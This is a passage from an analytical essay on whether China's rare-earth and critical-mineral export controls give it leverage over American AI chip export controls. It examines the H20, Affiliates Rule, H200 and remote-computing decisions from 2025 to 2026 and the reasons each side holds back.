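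Chinese developers have made up for some of the shortage with foreign chips. RUSI's *Limits of Economic Deterrence in the US-China Tech Competition* describes how companies rushed to buy chips before controls took effect and turned to an underground market for banned Nvidia models. Others rented chips abroad, which the November 2026 rule now restricts. Camba reports that Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent postponed major training runs. The shortage has slowed Chinese developers, but Alibaba and Moonshot have since built models with more than two trillion parameters.

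The cost of this effort suggests that chips are much harder to replace than metals. The historian Chris Miller estimates that since 2014 China has invested about as much in chipmaking almost every year as the entire American CHIPS Act provided, according to Just Security. The act allocated $52.7 billion, so eleven years at that rate would come to

11 × $52.7 billion ≈ $580 billion

McGuire says that, by most estimates, rebuilding rare-earth production outside China would cost less than one CHIPS Act. If that and the figure for China's chip spending are roughly right, China has spent more than ten times as much on chips as its rivals would need to spend on rare earths, and it still cannot make the most advanced chips.

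Money does not remove every delay, though. In October 2025 McGuire thought a serious political push could bring substantial rare-earth production online in one to two years. Fourteen months later, production of dysprosium and terbium outside China was still very small.

In *China's real rare earth trump card*, the Chinese economist Albert Hu argues that American chip controls slowed China in some areas but also sped up its drive for self-sufficiency, and that harsh limits on rare earths would have the same effect on China's customers. He compares the Pentagon's support for MP Materials with the American military's purchases in the early 1960s, when it bought the whole output of the new integrated-circuit industry because civilian buyers found the chips too expensive.

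Replacing American chips is harder than replacing China's refined rare earths, because the best chips keep improving. A refinery that can make pure terbium oxide today will still be making the right product in 2035, while a Chinese factory that matches today's best Nvidia chip in 2035 will be years behind. China can still weaken American leverage without catching up completely, if its chips become good enough that losing the American ones would no longer change what Beijing does.

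### Would a mineral cut-off halt AI hardware?

Arguments about leverage often merge two claims. One is that companies could not make AI hardware without Chinese metals. The other is that shortages in other industries push Washington into relaxing its chip controls. China could have a great deal of political leverage even if companies could make AI hardware without its metals.

Natalucci and Rebucci believe that China and the United States deter each other, but write that China's rare-earth leverage cannot directly affect the companies at the core of America's technological advantage. In October 2025, Miller similarly told Schneider and Ottinger that a magnet cut-off might make it harder to build new machines but would not halt the chip industry. Miller was less certain about sputtering targets because nobody had tested a cut-off, but said the volumes were small enough for buyers to find other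 suppliers or buy in secret.

Over the following year, shortages of yttrium and germanium delayed some coating companies and equipment makers, but no chipmaker or server maker has reported stopping production for lack of these materials.

The damage so far has therefore been to growth. Suppose a chipmaker produces 100,000 wafers a month and has ordered machines to raise this to 130,000. If the machines arrive a year late, it keeps making 100,000 and loses 23% of its planned output for that year. Such a loss would hurt AI companies badly, because they want far more chips than they have, but it would do far less harm than a shutdown.

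A longer and stricter embargo might still stop some production lines. Companies and governments keep the size of their stocks secret, and spare parts wear out. China could also withhold cables, resistors and capacitors for servers, which Miller said still often come from there. Miller and McGuire expected such shortages to cause short-term pain, but McGuire doubted that many would hold back production for years.

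### Would harm to other industries loosen chip controls?

The political claim holds only if a shortage hurts people the White House cares about, the White House wants relief, and it gets that relief by loosening chip controls rather than by lowering tariffs or offering something else.

The evidence on car makers is strong. Miller observed that in the spring of 2025 the White House was very sensitive to any disruption of car makers' supplies.

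China's leverage over arms makers is weaker, even though they have fewer substitutes. Hart and Funaiole cite an estimate that one battery of the THAAD missile-defence system needs about 77 kilograms of gallium. That is 0.4% of reported annual American consumption, so the Pentagon could protect such a programme with a modest stockpile. China's ban on dual-use exports to American military users has also stayed in force throughout the truce. If harm to arms makers were enough to force a bargain, Washington would probably have pressed harder or offered more to end the ban.

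Voters are the hardest group to assess. In April 2025 the administration paused many of its tariffs after American shares, bonds and the dollar fell sharply, which suggests that it responds to market losses. But its own tariffs had caused most of those losses, and the pause excluded China.

Whether Washington pays in chip controls is the least certain step. Four decisions between July 2025 and November 2026 help to test it.

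### The H20 and the Affiliates Rule

The H20 reversal of July 2025 looks like a direct swap, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick described it as one, but magnet shipments to the United States were already recovering when Nvidia announced it. Washington may have been honouring its side of the June deal, but it was not waiting for shipments to resume. The Diplomat (2025) noted that the decision strengthened the belief that rare earths were Beijing's trump card. The Sun's *Chips for rare earths is US-China circuit breaker* also describes an exchange for continued supplies, but misdates the reversal to May.

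Soon after the London talks, CSIS expected the American concessions to cover aircraft parts and chip-design software, and did not list Nvidia's H20 chip. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* recounts that Beijing later accused Nvidia of breaking China's anti-monopoly law and ordered Chinese companies to stop buying Nvidia's products. Beijing would have been unlikely to do this if the H20 had been one of its main demands.

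Most likely, the magnet shortage made it possible to relax export controls, and Nvidia's lobbying helped get the H20 included. The evidence of a swap is stronger for chip-design software, because MOFCOM had specifically demanded that those restrictions be lifted. But Washington had imposed them only five weeks earlier, so lifting them just restored the earlier position.

Washington's suspension of the Affiliates Rule is the best evidence for the political claim. Both governments described it as part of an exchange in which China suspended its October controls. The Wire China's *The Chokepoint Race* (2025) says that the rare-earth restrictions forced Washington to delay the rule.

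The administration also had other reasons to retreat. President Trump wanted a successful summit and more soybean sales, and American exporters disliked having to investigate who owned their customers. But the administration had issued the rule only a month before Busan, knowing that exporters would have to do this. China's response explains the retreat better than anything else that changed in that month.

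McGuire had warned on 10 October that if Washington answered Beijing with a measure it considered necessary for national security anyway, it would have to withdraw that measure when Beijing withdrew its own, and might be unable to use it later. Something similar happened to the Affiliates Rule, which the Commerce Department had been preparing for some time. But the concession covered only a new rule. Companies already on the Entity List stayed there, and the controls on advanced chips remained in place, so Levin's word "veto" is too broad.

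### The H200 and the remote-computing rule

Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China is the hardest to attribute to China's leverage over minerals. No official on either side is known to have linked the two. Natalucci and Rebucci list the decision among the signs of détente after Busan, along with Washington dropping planned sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security over cyber-attacks on American telecom companies. A wish to protect the truce may therefore have contributed to the decision.

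But the administration had enough other reasons to allow the H200 sales, including its share of the revenue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was also an ally of the president. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes a "sliding scale" policy, in which the United States lets China buy better chips as American technology advances, in the hope of deepening China's dependence. Camba defends the H200 sales on those grounds, since the chip was two generations behind Nvidia's best. And if Washington allowed the sales in order to secure metals, it gained little, because gallium outside China reached a record price four months later.

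The remote-computing rule is evidence that China does not have a general veto over American chip controls. It took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, while rare-earth shipments to the United States were still far below their level before the 2025 escalation, according to AsiaOne. The administration tightened its chip controls even though China could have made that shortage worse.

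Domestic politics probably explains the timing. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) reports that Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department was already under pressure over reports that it had ignored smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Morrison Foerster also noted predictions of intense congressional oversight. The midterm elections had just passed, so the White House may have worried less about factory closures.

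The Straits Times offers another explanation, that Trump often threatens or punishes Beijing over technology just before a meeting. In that case the rule may be partly a bargaining tool that Washington could soften in exchange for a concession, which would make it a fifth case.

Fear of China may still have affected what the rule covered. Washington exempted some commercial uses and left the much broader Affiliates Rule suspended, though it could have had ordinary business reasons for both choices. The four decisions support the narrower political claim that Beijing can use minerals to make Washington reverse a new measure that threatens many Chinese companies, but has not made it abandon its main chip controls or stop adding to them.

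### Why neither side uses its full power

Lost sales restrain the United States more than China. Natalucci and Rebucci estimate that China accounts for a third to a half of world demand for chips. American designers use that revenue to develop their next products. Nvidia alone expected up to $5 billion in revenue from its H20 chips in a single quarter, according to The Sun. China's metal exports earn far less, but its refiners also lose customers. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Export Controls* found only subtle signs of discontent in the Chinese industry after the October 2025 rules, and noted that censorship makes open opposition difficult.

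The greater risk for Beijing is that customers will find other suppliers, a risk Hu describes. Resources for the Future's *The Strategic Game of Rare Earths* (2025) uses game theory to examine why China may favour only temporary export limits.

Whether China gains more by cutting off supply or by only threatening to depends on how long buyers will stay dependent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full cut-off would win concessions worth 3 points but end China's leverage, because buyers would then build their own refineries. The threat alone wins 1 point a year while buyers remain dependent. If they would otherwise stay dependent for eight years, holding back is worth 8 points, and China should keep supplying them. If they will escape in two years whatever China does, holding back is worth only 2 points, and China should use its leverage while it can.

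The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, believes China is approaching that second situation, because refining capacity outside China grows with each month of the truce. There is some evidence that Beijing has thought about this. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University said in October 2025 that Chinese officials had noticed the United States trying to restart its rare-earth industry and wanted to show their leverage before the leaders met, according to The New York Times' *China’s Rare Earth Restrictions Aim to Beat U.S. at Its Own Game*. But for the metals that matter most to chipmakers, new supply is still so small that Beijing can probably wait without losing much leverage.

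Both governments also risk driving away countries they need. In April 2026 the EU's chamber of commerce in China warned that the rare-earth controls could damage China's reputation as a reliable supplier (Caixin, *Beijing’s Rare Earth Controls Risk Undermining China as a Reliable Supplier*, 2026). European companies that stop trusting China to supply them are more likely to sign the long-term contracts that new refineries need. Washington faces a similar problem in Singapore and Malaysia, where the November rule makes American chips harder to buy.

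Escalation might also spread beyond chips and metals. McGuire and Miller discussed how a licence requirement on 14-nanometre chips could lead China to withhold the active ingredients of medicines, and the United States might then respond with financial sanctions. Miller doubted that Washington could credibly threaten even the licence requirement, because restricting so many chips would disrupt the production of smartphones that Americans buy.

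Beijing has so far preferred measures it can adjust. *China's Strategic Design and Cautious Calibration of Rare Earth Leverage* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, argues that licensing lets Beijing raise or lower exports without committing to a permanent ban. *China's Long Economic War* (Liu 2026) likewise describes China's retaliation in 2025 as calibrated to leave room for negotiation. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, told Reuters in November 2026 that China had learned to fulfil its promises "step by step" so that it would always have something left to withhold.

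Nobody knows which government would give way first if both used their full leverage. Miller thinks China could endure more, because its leaders can ignore a temporary fall in living standards more easily than an American president can. McGuire agrees that China could endure more long-term hardship, but thinks a sudden loss of advanced chips would hurt its largest companies badly enough to change Xi's mind. The events of 2025 do not settle the question, because the worst shortages lasted only a few months and the United States never imposed the broad chip restrictions McGuire proposed.
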